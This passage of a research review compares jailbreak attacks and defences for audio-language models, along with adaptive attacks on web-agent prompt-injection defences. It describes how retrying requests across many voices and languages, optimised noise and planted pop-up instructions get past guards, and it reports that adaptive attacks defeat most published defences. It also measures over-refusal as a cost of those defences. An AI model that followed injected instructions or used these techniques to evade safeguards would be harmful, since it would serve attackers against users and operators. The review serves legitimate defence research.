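| Average of the six rows | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Over-refusal rate | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The average includes plain speech, as it does in JALMBench. Over the five attacks alone, the average is 28.0% without a defence, 19.0% with VoiceShield and 7.7% with the prompt.

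VoiceShield's developers reported far better results in *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). In their test of 947 clips, the guard missed seven of the 300 malicious ones and flagged one of the 647 safe ones. On Feng and colleagues' harmless requests, by contrast, adding the guard raised refusals by almost 14 percentage points. The difference probably comes from the clips. Ranjan and colleagues' safe examples include requests for the weather or a timer, whereas JailbreakBench chose its harmless requests to resemble the harmful ones in topic.

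The malicious training clips also explain why VoiceShield stops nearly all the spoken jailbreaks that state their request openly but still lets through more than half of the successful plain requests. Ranjan and colleagues trained it mainly to protect voice agents, using clips in which a speaker tells the system to ignore its instructions or asks for a password. The spoken jailbreaks use similar language to override the model's rules. A plain harmful question lacks that language, so it is less like the training data.

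Its design may also make it easy to distract. VoiceShield takes the sequence of vectors e₁ to e_T from Whisper's encoder and averages them:

h = (1/T) · Σₜ eₜ

A small classifier then classifies the single vector h. Ranjan and colleagues chose averaging because it emphasises whatever persists through the recording and gives less weight to brief events. A harmful request in a recording of mostly harmless talk is a brief event. The request won't vanish entirely, because the encoder mixes information between moments before the averaging. Nobody has tested whether averaging causes the failure.

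Random refusal gives a baseline for both defences. Refusing about 16% of all requests at random would match VoiceShield's over-refusal rate and cut the success rate of harmful requests placed among harmless talk from 16.5% to 13.8%. VoiceShield does slightly worse, with a success rate of 15.2%. Refusing about 35% at random would match the defensive prompt's over-refusal rate and cut the same attack's success rate to 10.7%, close to the 9.3% with the prompt. Both defences do much better than random refusal against role-play.

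### Searching over manners of speaking

VoiceShield does worst against the attack that retries a request in 20 manners of speaking, lowering its success rate only from 45.8% to 44.1%. The recordings vary in accent, emotion, age, gender, pace and language, and about 86% of them are in one of nine languages other than English. Ranjan and colleagues trained VoiceShield only on English and warn that it won't work reliably on other languages. Much of this failure could therefore come from missing language coverage, which a developer can fix with more data. Data in other languages wouldn't help against 20 edits of the sound in English, which VoiceShield also does little to stop.

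The defensive prompt cuts the same attack to 9.8%. Whether a defence misses the same requests each time may matter more here than how often it misses. If a defence lets through 10% of tries, 20 tries per request will break only 10% of requests if it always fails on the same ones, but 88% if it fails at random on each try. A prompt that makes the model refuse a request in any voice is closer to the first case, and a guard that misses certain voices or languages is closer to the second. The JALMBench grid also fits this explanation, since AdaShield removes 32% of successful attacks that use randomly edited recordings and Llama Guard removes 18%.

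The prompt isn't reliable on every model, however. On the smaller MOSS-Audio model, the attack success rate across 20 manners of speaking rose from 12% to 22% with the prompt. On Voxtral-Small, that rate fell from 66% to 5%, but the success rate for requests placed among harmless talk rose from 39% to 50%.

The results for single models also show that the formula for repeated tries can overestimate or underestimate success. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 22% of the plain requests. At that rate, 20 independent tries would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured rate was 55% because many requests failed in every version. Phi-4-multimodal gave harmful answers to 2% of the plain requests, for which the formula predicts 33%, but the measured rate was 53%. Two answers out of 100 give only a rough estimate of that 2% rate, but 20 edits of the English recording succeeded only 13% of the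 time on the same model. Both tests used 20 tries, so the extra successes must come from the voices and languages.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced this kind of attack, found no clear link between the alterations that succeed and the content of the request. A defender therefore can't easily predict which altered version of a request will succeed.

This seems to conflict with JALMBench, which reports that accents make little difference. Plain harmful speech succeeded 22.1% of the time on average in both American and British accents, 24.5% in an Indian accent and 23.8% in an Australian one. Recordings by six human speakers averaged 21.5%, which suggests that synthetic speech is a fair substitute in this test.

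But those averages combine large increases on some models with large decreases on others. A British accent raised the rate on Spirit LM from 27.2% to 39.8% and halved it on SALMONN, from 38.6% to 19.1%. Languages show the same pattern. Every other language tested had a lower average than English, yet Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 27.2% of requests in Portuguese and 7.3% in English.

Like the attacks in a suite, two accents can also succeed on different requests, so an attacker gains by trying both. In JALMBench, trying 18 edits of each recording raised the attack success rate from 21.5% to 54.2%. The studies are therefore consistent, because changing the voice once has little effect on average, and the danger comes from being able to change it repeatedly.

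### How a model takes in sound

Audio-language models also differ in how far their text safety training carries over to speech. The table gives JALMBench's attack success rates for plain harmful requests on the ten open models. Seven of them convert sound into continuous vectors, and the other three convert it into discrete tokens from a fixed set, much as they do with text.

| Model | Form of the sound | Typed | Spoken |
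|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | continuous | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Freeze-Omni | continuous | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| DiVA | continuous | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | continuous | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| SALMONN | continuous | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | discrete | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| SpeechGPT | discrete | 29.8 | 20.7 |
| Spirit LM | discrete | 56.1 | 27.2 |

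To explain the gap, Peng and colleagues plotted the last-layer hidden states of LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice. In LLaMA-Omni, typed requests formed separate groups for harmless, harmful and jailbreak inputs, but all spoken requests fell into one cluster. Its safety training therefore seems to have had no signal for telling harmful spoken requests from harmless ones. In Qwen2-Audio, the spoken groups stayed separate, and in GLM-4-Voice, the spoken and typed groups overlapped.

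Peng and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens, with training on mixed sequences of speech and text, are the most promising design. The evidence for discrete tokens is weak. Five of the seven continuous models have a gap of about three points or less, so continuous vectors don't cause the problem by themselves. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM refuse more often when a request is spoken, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to poor understanding of speech. The remaining evidence is GLM-4-Voice, but its rate for spoken requests is 26.4% in two other tables in the paper, which would make its gap nearly eight points. Training that ties speech to text is the better explanation for a small gap, since Qwen2-Audio closes the gap with continuous vectors.

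Tying speech closely to text has a drawback. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, argue that it carries over the weaknesses of text safety training along with its strengths. Take pairs of typed and spoken jailbreaks with the same content, and let δ be the KL divergence between the hidden states they produce, a measure of how far two distributions differ. The probabilities of an unsafe answer then obey

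|P_spoken − P_typed| ≤ √(δ/2)

If a typed jailbreak works 80% of the time and δ is 0.02, the spoken version works at least 70% of the time. When δ is 2 or more, the bound is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If a system transcribes speech perfectly and passes on only the text, δ is zero and every jailbreak that works as text also works when read aloud.

The bound applies only to inputs like those used to measure δ, because a model can treat typed and spoken versions of short questions alike but respond differently to the two versions of long ones. Qwen2-Audio treats plain requests alike in both forms, but the story-within-a-story attack succeeded 62.2% of the time when typed and 28.9% when spoken. Matching refusal rates on plain requests therefore don't show that a defence tested on typed jailbreaks will work equally well on spoken ones.

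### The time that attacks and defences take

Attacks that make more tries take longer. Feng and colleagues measured about 12 seconds per request for the role-play attack, including making the recording and judging the answer. Trying 20 manners of speaking, the strongest attack, took 75 seconds, and trying 20 edits of the sound took 58. Without a defence, the role-play attack is therefore the more efficient use of the attacker's time, with a 37.6% success rate in about a sixth of the time the strongest attack needs.

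Peng and colleagues found that success rates above 60% usually took at least 100 seconds, which they consider impractical for real attackers. That seems optimistic, because two minutes of computing is not much for someone who wants one harmful answer, and an attacker can run many attempts at once. The number of queries may be a more serious obstacle, because an operator can limit an account or suspend it after repeated refusals. Neither study tests such a limit.

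Defences do increase the number of tries an attack needs. Randomly edited recordings needed 58 tries on average before the first success on an undefended model, 106 with AdaShield and 118 with Azure. For persuasive rewording, AdaShield raised the average only from 12.7 to 14.7. These averages leave out requests on which the attack never succeeded, so they understate how many tries it takes to attack a defended model.

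VoiceShield adds only a small delay for honest users, about 0.14 seconds per request, and it can save time overall because blocked requests never reach the model. The defensive prompt also seemed to speed up answers, from 6.3 to 4.5 seconds, but this comparison covers only the harmless and harmful requests that all ten models answered, and there were just two of these with the prompt and 23 without it. Using a large audio-language model as the guard is slower. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) reports 3.2 seconds per clip for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio, against 1.4 for its own smaller system, which was the only one run locally.

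### Output filters or prompts

Peng and colleagues recommend output filters because they found that filters give strong protection with almost no loss of usefulness. Feng and colleagues found that a defensive prompt protects better than a guard but makes the model refuse more. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a defensive prompt had the lowest average attack success rate in both studies, and Feng and colleagues didn't test an output filter. Their guard, VoiceShield, screens the spoken request instead of the answer.

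The two teams also measured usefulness differently. Peng and colleagues asked the models 455 spoken multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Average accuracy was 40.3% without a defence, 40.2% with Llama Guard and 34.0% with AdaShield. But the answer to such a question is usually a letter or a short phrase, which contains nothing for a filter to block, so Llama Guard's good result is only weak evidence of a low over-refusal rate.

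The same quiz is a better test of prompts, but the average obscures large differences between models. AdaShield lowered GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy only from 88.6% to 84.0%, while DiVA's fell from 36.0% to 9.7%. Several models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing even without a defence, so they had little accuracy to lose. The prompt's wording probably contributed to the losses. Peng and colleagues adapted AdaShield by changing "image" to "audio", so the model is still told to look for "text or items" in a recording. Their version also lacks the instruction to carry out safe requests, which AdaShield's developers had found important for usefulness.

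Feng and colleagues' prompt includes an instruction to answer harmless requests normally, including educational and fictional ones on sensitive topics, but the over-refusal rate still rose to 46.1%. The increase depends heavily on the model. Voxtral-Small refused 1% of harmless requests without the prompt and 51% with it. MiDashengLM refused fewer harmless requests with the prompt than with VoiceShield (14% against 22%), and its average attack success rate was half as high.

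Averaged over all ten models, the two defences raised over-refusal by similar amounts for each percentage point they took off attack success. VoiceShield lowered success over the five attacks by 9.0 points and raised over-refusal by 13.6, a ratio of 1.5. The prompt lowered success by 20.3 points and raised over-refusal by 29.0, a ratio of 1.4. An operator who faces mostly openly stated jailbreaks in English would still do better with VoiceShield, and one who faces persistent attackers would do better with the prompt.

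In JALMBench, which defence works better also depends on the model. AdaShield reduced the average attack success rate on Gemini 2.0 from 61.7% to 20.7%, compared with 27.2% for Llama Guard. On GLM-4-Voice, AdaShield reduced it only from 55.1% to 53.5%, while Llama Guard reduced it to 43.1%.

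## Audio-specific defences re-tested by another team

Most of the prompts and guards that researchers have tried on speech come from work on text or images. Three teams designed defences specifically for audio-language models (SPIRIT, ALMGuard and SARSteer), and each reported large drops in attack success. In *AEGIS* (September 2026), Liao, Chiu and colleagues re-tested ALMGuard and SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio to compare them with a new defence of their own. ALMGuard gave no protection in that test. SARSteer gave some, but with it, the model refused more than three quarters of the harmless requests.

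### SPIRIT: replacing the activations that noise disturbs

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly et al., 2025) tested only optimised noise. The team used recordings of 246 harmful questions, each read by three synthetic voices, and computed noise for every recording with full access to the model. The noise succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. None of the recordings worked without noise or with random noise instead.

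SPIRIT rests on the idea that such noise acts through a small number of sensitive neurons. To find them, it compares each neuron's activation (its output) on the clean recording x and on the attacked recording x + δ, averaged over the L positions in the sequence:

ΔA = (1/L) · Σₙ |A(xₙ + δₙ) − A(xₙ)|

It then takes the few per cent of neurons with the largest differences and either replaces their activations with those from the clean recording (patching), sets them to zero (pruning) or adds a constant to them. The table shows some results on Qwen2-Audio, including a score from 1 to 10 for how useful the model's answers to ordinary audio questions were.

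| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 6.77 |
| Weak random noise added to the recording | 2.4 | 5.96 |
| Denoising the recording | 0.8 | 6.28 |
| Patching 10% of the audio encoder | 0.1 | 6.41 |
| Patching 20% of the language model | 1.0 | 6.83 |
| Pruning 20% of the language model | 9.6 | 5.64 |

SPIRIT achieves its main result, about 99% protection with no loss of usefulness, by patching the language model. Ordinary denoising stops about as many attacks, so SPIRIT's advantage is that it keeps the model more useful.

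The two columns also describe different systems. Djanibekov and colleagues measured safety by patching from the original clean recording, which a real defender doesn't have, but measured usefulness by patching from a denoised copy. Since the clean recordings never produced a harmful answer, patching enough neurons from them was bound to work. The test shows how few neurons need to be patched, but not how well SPIRIT protects a model when only the attacked recording is available.

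The judge was a list of phrases, and it counted broken output as safe. Adding a constant in the encoder appeared to stop every attack, but it also raised the share of words the model got wrong when transcribing ordinary speech from 3% to 86%.

### ALMGuard: adding a signal that triggers refusals

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) changes the recording instead of the model, adding one fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every input. The team computed this pattern with the same kind of search that an optimised-noise attack uses, but searched for a pattern that makes the model refuse. They trained it on 50 harmful recordings altered by three kinds of attack.

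A pattern spread over all 128 frequency bands made the model much worse at understanding speech. Jin and colleagues therefore scored each band f by

s(f) = g_safe(f) / (g_speech(f) + ε)

where g_safe measures how strongly a small change in the band affects refusal, g_speech measures how strongly it affects transcription, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On Qwen2-Audio they kept the 48 bands with the highest scores. With this selection, the share of words transcribed wrongly rose from 6.9% to 8.7%, compared with 26.9% when the pattern covered every band.

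The abstract gives an average attack success rate of 4.6% across four models. That figure matches the average for one attack, AdvWave, which puts optimised noise after the request. Across all six attacks, the average fell from 41.6% to 14.6%. The results for Qwen2-Audio, in per cent, show which attacks the defence protects against.

| Attack | Used in training | No defence | Random noise | ALMGuard |
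|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise after the request (AdvWave) | yes | 86.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Optimised noise over the request | yes | 80.8 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| One optimised sound before every request | no | 54.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| Repeated rewording | yes | 45.0 | 40.4 | 34.9 |
| Persuasive rewording | no | 47.6 | 50.3 | 46.2 |
| Examples of harmful answers | no | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

ALMGuard nearly eliminates most of the noise attacks but hardly affects persuasive rewording, whose success rate fell from 47.6% to 46.2%, a difference of two requests out of 145. Adding plain random noise works almost as well against two of the three noise attacks, as it did in the SPIRIT study. On LLaMA-Omni, however, random noise left AdvWave's success rate at 54.8%, while ALMGuard cut it to 2.9%. ALMGuard also cut the success rate of repeated rewording on that model from 40.9% to 12.8%, so its pattern must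 do more there than disrupt fragile noise.

### SARSteer: a refusal direction taken from text

SARSteer adds a refusal direction to the model's hidden states, much like the steering methods for images. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) first tried directions computed from speech. Adding one that pointed from harmful to harmless spoken requests raised the attack success rate on spoken FigStep questions from 51.6% to 84.0%. Adding another, which pointed from requests the model answered to requests it refused, raised it to 90.8%. They attribute the first result to the large distance between harmful and harmless speech inside the model. A simpler explanation for that result is that the direction made harmful requests look harmless, but the second result supports their view that directions taken from speech are unreliable.

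Their solution has three steps:

1. Run 100 harmful spoken requests with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." The average difference in hidden states is the refusal vector v.
2. Find the ten directions along which the hidden states of harmless requests vary most, and remove v's components along them. If U holds these directions, the result is v⊥ = v − UUᵀv.
3. Add a small multiple of v⊥ to the hidden states while the model answers.

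For example, if v is (3, 4) and harmless requests vary only in the first number, SARSteer keeps (0, 4). The second step is meant to prevent over-refusal.

On Qwen2-Audio, SARSteer cut the attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8% on the FigStep questions and from 48.8% to 18.0% on AJailBench, a collection of spoken jailbreaks. To measure over-refusal, Lin and colleagues reworded harmful requests into similar harmless ones, for instance by asking for an official bank statement instead of a fake one. They report a balanced refusal rate,

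(1 + refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests) / 2

which rose from 70.2% to 80.0% on the FigStep pairs. On newer models the gains were smaller. The FigStep attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni and only from 34.0% to 30.0% on Voxtral-Mini, with 0.8% of harmless requests refused on each.

### AEGIS and the left-out benchmark

AEGIS starts from the same idea as one account of image jailbreaks, that the model represents the harm internally but doesn't refuse. Liao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at each layer of six audio-language models. From the middle layers on, the classifiers got better at distinguishing successful jailbreaks from harmless requests, while the probability of refusal words stayed near zero.

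The defence therefore has two trained parts, and the model itself stays frozen. A small network reads the hidden state at one middle layer and produces a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g exceeds a threshold, it switches on adapters, small sets of extra weights, in later layers. These change the hidden state h to

h + α · g · B(A(h))

where A and B are the adapter's matrices. AEGIS raises the strength α step by step until the model's output meets a criterion for refusal. With the adapters always on, over-refusal on Qwen2-Audio rose by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 when the risk score controlled them.

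Liao and colleagues used three benchmarks: AJailBench, two parts of JALMBench, and only the conversations between several speakers from SACRED-Bench. In one part of JALMBench, the speech spells out key words, and the other part varies voices and languages. SACRED-Bench, from *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, mixes harmless and harmful content in one recording.

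When the training data included examples from all three benchmarks, AEGIS cut the average attack success rate, which the paper calls the unsafe rate, from 17.9% to 0.4%. When each benchmark in turn was left out of training and used only for testing, the average was 2.6%, so most of the protection carried over to attacks that AEGIS had not seen. Over-refusal rose by about 7 points on average in these tests, close to the 6.3 points with full training.

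AEGIS did worse than its average on Voxtral-Small, where it stopped fewer than half of the attacks that succeeded without a defence. The attack success rate fell from 18.9% to 10.3% with AJailBench left out, and from 22.8% to 13.2% with JALMBench left out. Leaving out a benchmark doesn't guarantee that its requests are new, because Feng and colleagues describe both benchmarks as drawing on existing text collections.

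On Qwen2-Audio, AEGIS did slightly better on two benchmarks when they were left out of its training. On one of them, SACRED-Bench, the attack success rate was 0% without it in training and 1.6% with it. One possible reason is that the risk score responds to anything unlike an ordinary request. The harmless examples in training and the harmless test requests, which came from XSTest, were all plain instructions read aloud. A recording of several people talking would therefore stand out even if the conversation were innocent. Testing AEGIS on harmless conversations would show whether it detects harm or an unusual format.

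### The comparison on Qwen2-Audio

The table shows attack success rates in per cent, and the rise in over-refusal on spoken XSTest requests in percentage points. Without a defence, the over-refusal rate was 36.8%. RRS and OmniSteer are safety-training methods. For the AEGIS row, the tested benchmark was left out of training.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Rise in over-refusal |
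|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 16.70 | 42.45 | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.09 | 22.73 | 43.55 | 12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.43 | 6.13 | 26.91 | 41.6 |
| Transcribing the speech first | 12.15 | 31.09 | 3.17 | 1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.73 | 26.96 | 33.94 | 12.0 |
| RRS | 11.61 | 26.32 | 38.71 | 11.3 |
| OmniSteer | 12.21 | 17.02 | 42.96 | 0.8 |
| AEGIS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 5.3 |

Among the rival defences, SARSteer has the best results on two benchmarks, but its over-refusal rate is 78.4%. Refusing about two thirds of all requests at random would produce the same over-refusal rate and leave attack success rates of about 4.3%, 5.7% and 14.5%. None of SARSteer's three attack success rates is lower than these. SARSteer would probably compare better if over-refusal were measured on everyday requests instead of XSTest's.

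Transcription almost stops the SACRED-Bench attack, perhaps because it turns the harmful part of the conversation into text, where safety training is strongest. On JALMBench, however, transcription nearly doubles the attack success rate. Qwen2-Audio may understand those attacks better as text, since the story-within-a-story attack in Peng and colleagues' tests also worked much more often on that model when typed.

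Five of the six rival defences did worse on JALMBench than no defence, four of them by at least six points. A shared cause, such as a difference in how Liao and colleagues ran the undefended model, is more likely than five separate failures, but the paper doesn't discuss the pattern.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

The type of attack explains most of the gap for ALMGuard. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built AJailBench from 1,495 text jailbreaks read aloud, and put recordings with optimised distortions in a separate set. Liao and colleagues used 1,490 recordings from a subset they call "Origin", which is probably the first set. Their other two benchmarks don't rely on optimised noise either. The re-run therefore tested ALMGuard almost entirely on attacks that work through words and voices, and Jin and colleagues' own tests on the same model had already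 shown almost no benefit against persuasive rewording. The two sets of results are compatible, and the headline figure of 4.6% is a poor guide to spoken jailbreaks in general.

SARSteer removed a similar share of successful attacks in both tests on AJailBench, 63% in its developers' test and 65% in the re-run. But the attack success rate against undefended Qwen2-Audio was 48.8% in one study and 12.6% in the other. Retraining a defence can't affect an undefended model, so this difference must come from the judge, the choice of recordings or the way the teams ran the model.

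Lin and colleagues judged the answers with a model trained for the SORRY-Bench safety test, as Jin and colleagues had, while Liao and colleagues used Llama Guard 3. When people checked 500 of the SORRY-Bench judge's verdicts, they found 186 harmful answers where the judge had flagged 226. That overcount is too small to explain a fourfold difference by itself. Llama Guard may also have missed harmful answers, but nobody has published both judges' verdicts on the same set of answers.

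The two SARSteer studies disagree mainly about over-refusal. The balanced refusal rate that Lin and colleagues report implies that the model refused at most about 40% of the harmless FigStep requests, even assuming it refused every harmful one, compared with 21.6% before. The re-run found 78.4% on XSTest. The studies used different harmless test requests and different training data, because Liao and colleagues retrained SARSteer and the other rival defences on the data they used for AEGIS. SARSteer uses harmless examples to decide which parts of the refusal vector to remove. Lin and colleagues chose examples that closely resembled harmful requests, whereas about half of the harmless sources for AEGIS were general instructions, which may protect borderline requests less well. The published results aren't enough to separate this effect from that of the different test requests.

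Lin and colleagues found that the strength of the steering largely controls the balance between attack success and helpfulness, but the re-run includes results for only one steering strength. With weaker steering, the model might have let more attacks through but refused far fewer harmless requests.

Developers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Lin and colleagues re-ran RRS with 100 training examples, compared with the 2,100 its developers had used. They found no benefit and acknowledged that the small dataset was the likely cause. RRS did poorly again in the AEGIS comparison, where AEGIS came first. This doesn't show that either team treated its rivals unfairly, but both teams had a method of their own in the comparison. Running the original versions of ALMGuard and SARSteer on the AEGIS benchmarks, with both judges scoring the same answers, would separate the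 effect of retraining from the effect of scoring.

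## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Liao and colleagues compared audio defences on existing recordings, which nobody had adjusted to get past ALMGuard, SARSteer or AEGIS. Most results so far come from fixed test sets like this, in which the tester prepares the attacks in advance and runs the same ones against every defence. An adaptive attacker knows something about the defence, tries an attack and changes it based on the result.

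Let 𝒜 be every attack that a given kind of attacker could carry out, and S the few that a tester tries. Then

best-of-suite rate over S ≤ best-of-suite rate over 𝒜

because extra attacks can only break more requests. A high rate over S proves that the defence is weak. A low rate may mean that the defence is strong or that the tester chose the wrong attacks. Adaptive testing is an attempt to rule out the second explanation.

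### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first learned this from image classifiers, which attackers fool by adding small amounts of noise to an image. The usual search for such noise follows the gradient, which describes how the classifier's output changes with each pixel. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, so the search failed even though noise that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers worked around the obfuscated gradients and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

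They also listed signs that a search has failed, such as attacks becoming less successful when the noise limit is raised, or sometimes failing even when noise is unlimited. Malik and colleagues' search on standard CLIP showed the first sign.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out guidelines that ask developers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and try hard to break their own defence. A defence may use a secret, such as a random choice made afresh for each input, but only if the secret is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's answers. The paper describes resistance to non-adaptive attacks as "necessary but not sufficient".

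Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed the more basic problem that many developers ran standard attacks badly. Their AutoAttack suite runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported on 48 of 49 models, and more than 10 percentage points lower on 13. AutoAttack is itself a fixed test, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum. The public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack but also accepts adaptive tests, so that developers can't succeed just by fitting their defences to the suite.

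### Why a weak adaptive attack proves little

By 2020, nearly all new classifier defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences and broke them all. In one case, the developers had reported 48% accuracy under attack because their search for attacks stopped too early. Taking larger steps in the same search cut accuracy to 26%, and running it for longer cut it to 10%. With repeats and a second type of attack, accuracy fell to zero.

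Another of the thirteen defences protects speech recognition by transcribing part of a recording separately and raising an alarm if the result doesn't match the corresponding part of the full transcript. The developers had tried three adaptive attacks, but these sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of a mistake, because an attacker with unlimited noise can drown out the recording. Their own attack succeeded every time, with only slightly more noise than it needed on an undefended system.

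Evaluations of defences often made the mistake of reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defence, and E2AT's adaptive tests share this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Language models may change that. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can break image defences unaided, and newer benchmarks use them to adapt attacks.

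### From text defences to images and sound

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks got past twelve published text defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The twelve include warning prompts, guard models and training on known attacks, all of which also exist for images and sound. A near-zero attack success rate on fixed pictures or recordings is therefore weak evidence that the multimodal versions would withstand an attacker who adapts.

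The result doesn't show how much those versions' performance would drop, and some multimodal defences, such as denoising a picture, have no counterpart among the twelve. It also doesn't rank the twelve, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks. Images and sound could make adapting easier for an attacker with access to the model, since pixels and waveforms can change in tiny steps, while text changes a whole token at a time.

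### A benchmark with planted instructions

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on defences that inspect screenshots. They studied web agents, models that click and type on websites for a user. The attack is a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model will read.

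In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and an attacker plants an instruction to make the model act against the user's interests. That instruction may look harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help. A jailbreaker also sees every answer and can tailor each try to one request. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), someone who plants an instruction usually doesn't know what the user will ask for, and may be able to count successes but not failures.

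The benchmark's attack is an ordinary-looking pop-up. Its button leads to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a fake permission page, but the screenshot doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues combined ten websites, six pop-ups and these three outcomes into 180 pages for each of two agents, both based on Qwen3-VL-8B. The computer-use agent sees only screenshots, while the browser-use agent also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields.

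The researchers tested three types of defence. Detectors look for planted instructions in the page, a guard called DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, and prompt defences add warnings or examples to the agent's instructions. There were three settings:

- Fixed: the attacker knows nothing about the defence and uses the default page.
- Adaptive: the attacker knows how the defence works but has no access to its weights. A language model rewrites the page using feedback from the defence, for up to ten rounds. The default page counts as one of the ten.
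- Transferred: the attacker takes pages that worked on one agent and uses them on another without further changes.

The table gives compromise rates, the percentage of runs in which the agent took the harmful action before the defence intervened. The "older pages" column covers download pages from VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious instruction openly.

| Defence | Type | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, older pages | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
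|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3 | – | 82.7 | 92.0 | – |
| WARD-0.8B | detector | 88.7 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 96.3 |
| WARD-2B | detector | 87.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | detector | 15.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| Image classifier | detector | 89.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 | 92.0 | 96.9 |
| Text classifier | detector | 89.3 | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA with a detection prompt | detector | 89.3 | 95.9 | 82.7 | 92.0 | 95.9 |
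| DeAction | action guard | 70.4 | 74.1 | 32.7 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| VPI-Bench warning | prompt | 89.4 | 96.7 | 67.3 | 96.5 | 99.1 |
| Pop-ups warning | prompt | 91.9 | 94.8 | 67.3 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| WASP warning | prompt | 93.7 | 97.4 | 69.2 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples (ICD) | prompt | 90.9 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

Adaptive attacks succeed about 92% of the time on average against both agents, but most of these defences had already failed on the fixed pages. WARD-2B stopped every attack on the older pages but almost none on the new fixed ones, so a different fixed test was enough to expose its weakness. SnapGuard did well on both fixed sets and failed only when the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and an attacker can change a page's appearance without changing what its button does.

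The benchmark doesn't include an adaptive search against an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much of each increase came from making the page more persuasive to the agent. The two classifiers and the LLaVA prompt are a rough substitute for having no defence, because they raised no alarms on the fixed pages. Adaptive attacks against them succeeded 94–97% of the time. Compared with that, SnapGuard and DeAction still stopped some attacks, as did the worked examples on the computer-use agent.

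In the transferred setting, Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs and tried them on agents based on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Depending on the agent and model, average compromise rates were 83–95% with detectors, 87–95% with DeAction and 82–94% with prompt defences. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because they cover only pages that had already worked on the first agent. On these pages, the defences mostly lowered the rate by less than one percentage point compared with no defence.

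### False alarms and a retrained detector

The detectors raised no alarms on harmless pages, some of which had a cookie banner, but DeAction raised alarms in 5 of 60 runs with the computer-use agent and 43 of 60 with the browser-use agent. Stopping 43 of every 60 runs at random would have cut the browser-use agent's compromise rate on the fixed pages to about 25%, far below the 70.4% measured with DeAction. This may be partly because an ordinary task takes several steps, each of which can set off an alarm, while a malicious download takes one click. Zhang and colleagues also replaced DeAction's original guard model with Qwen3-VL-8B, so the published version may do better.

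They then trained WARD-2B on their attack pages, which cut the compromise rate to zero on both agents. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the computer-use agent and 76.7% on the browser-use agent. Their pre-retraining rates for WARD-2B are the ones for the fixed pages, so the zero apparently comes from a fixed test too. A new adaptive search against the retrained detector would show whether the protection lasts.

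### What an adaptive test must state

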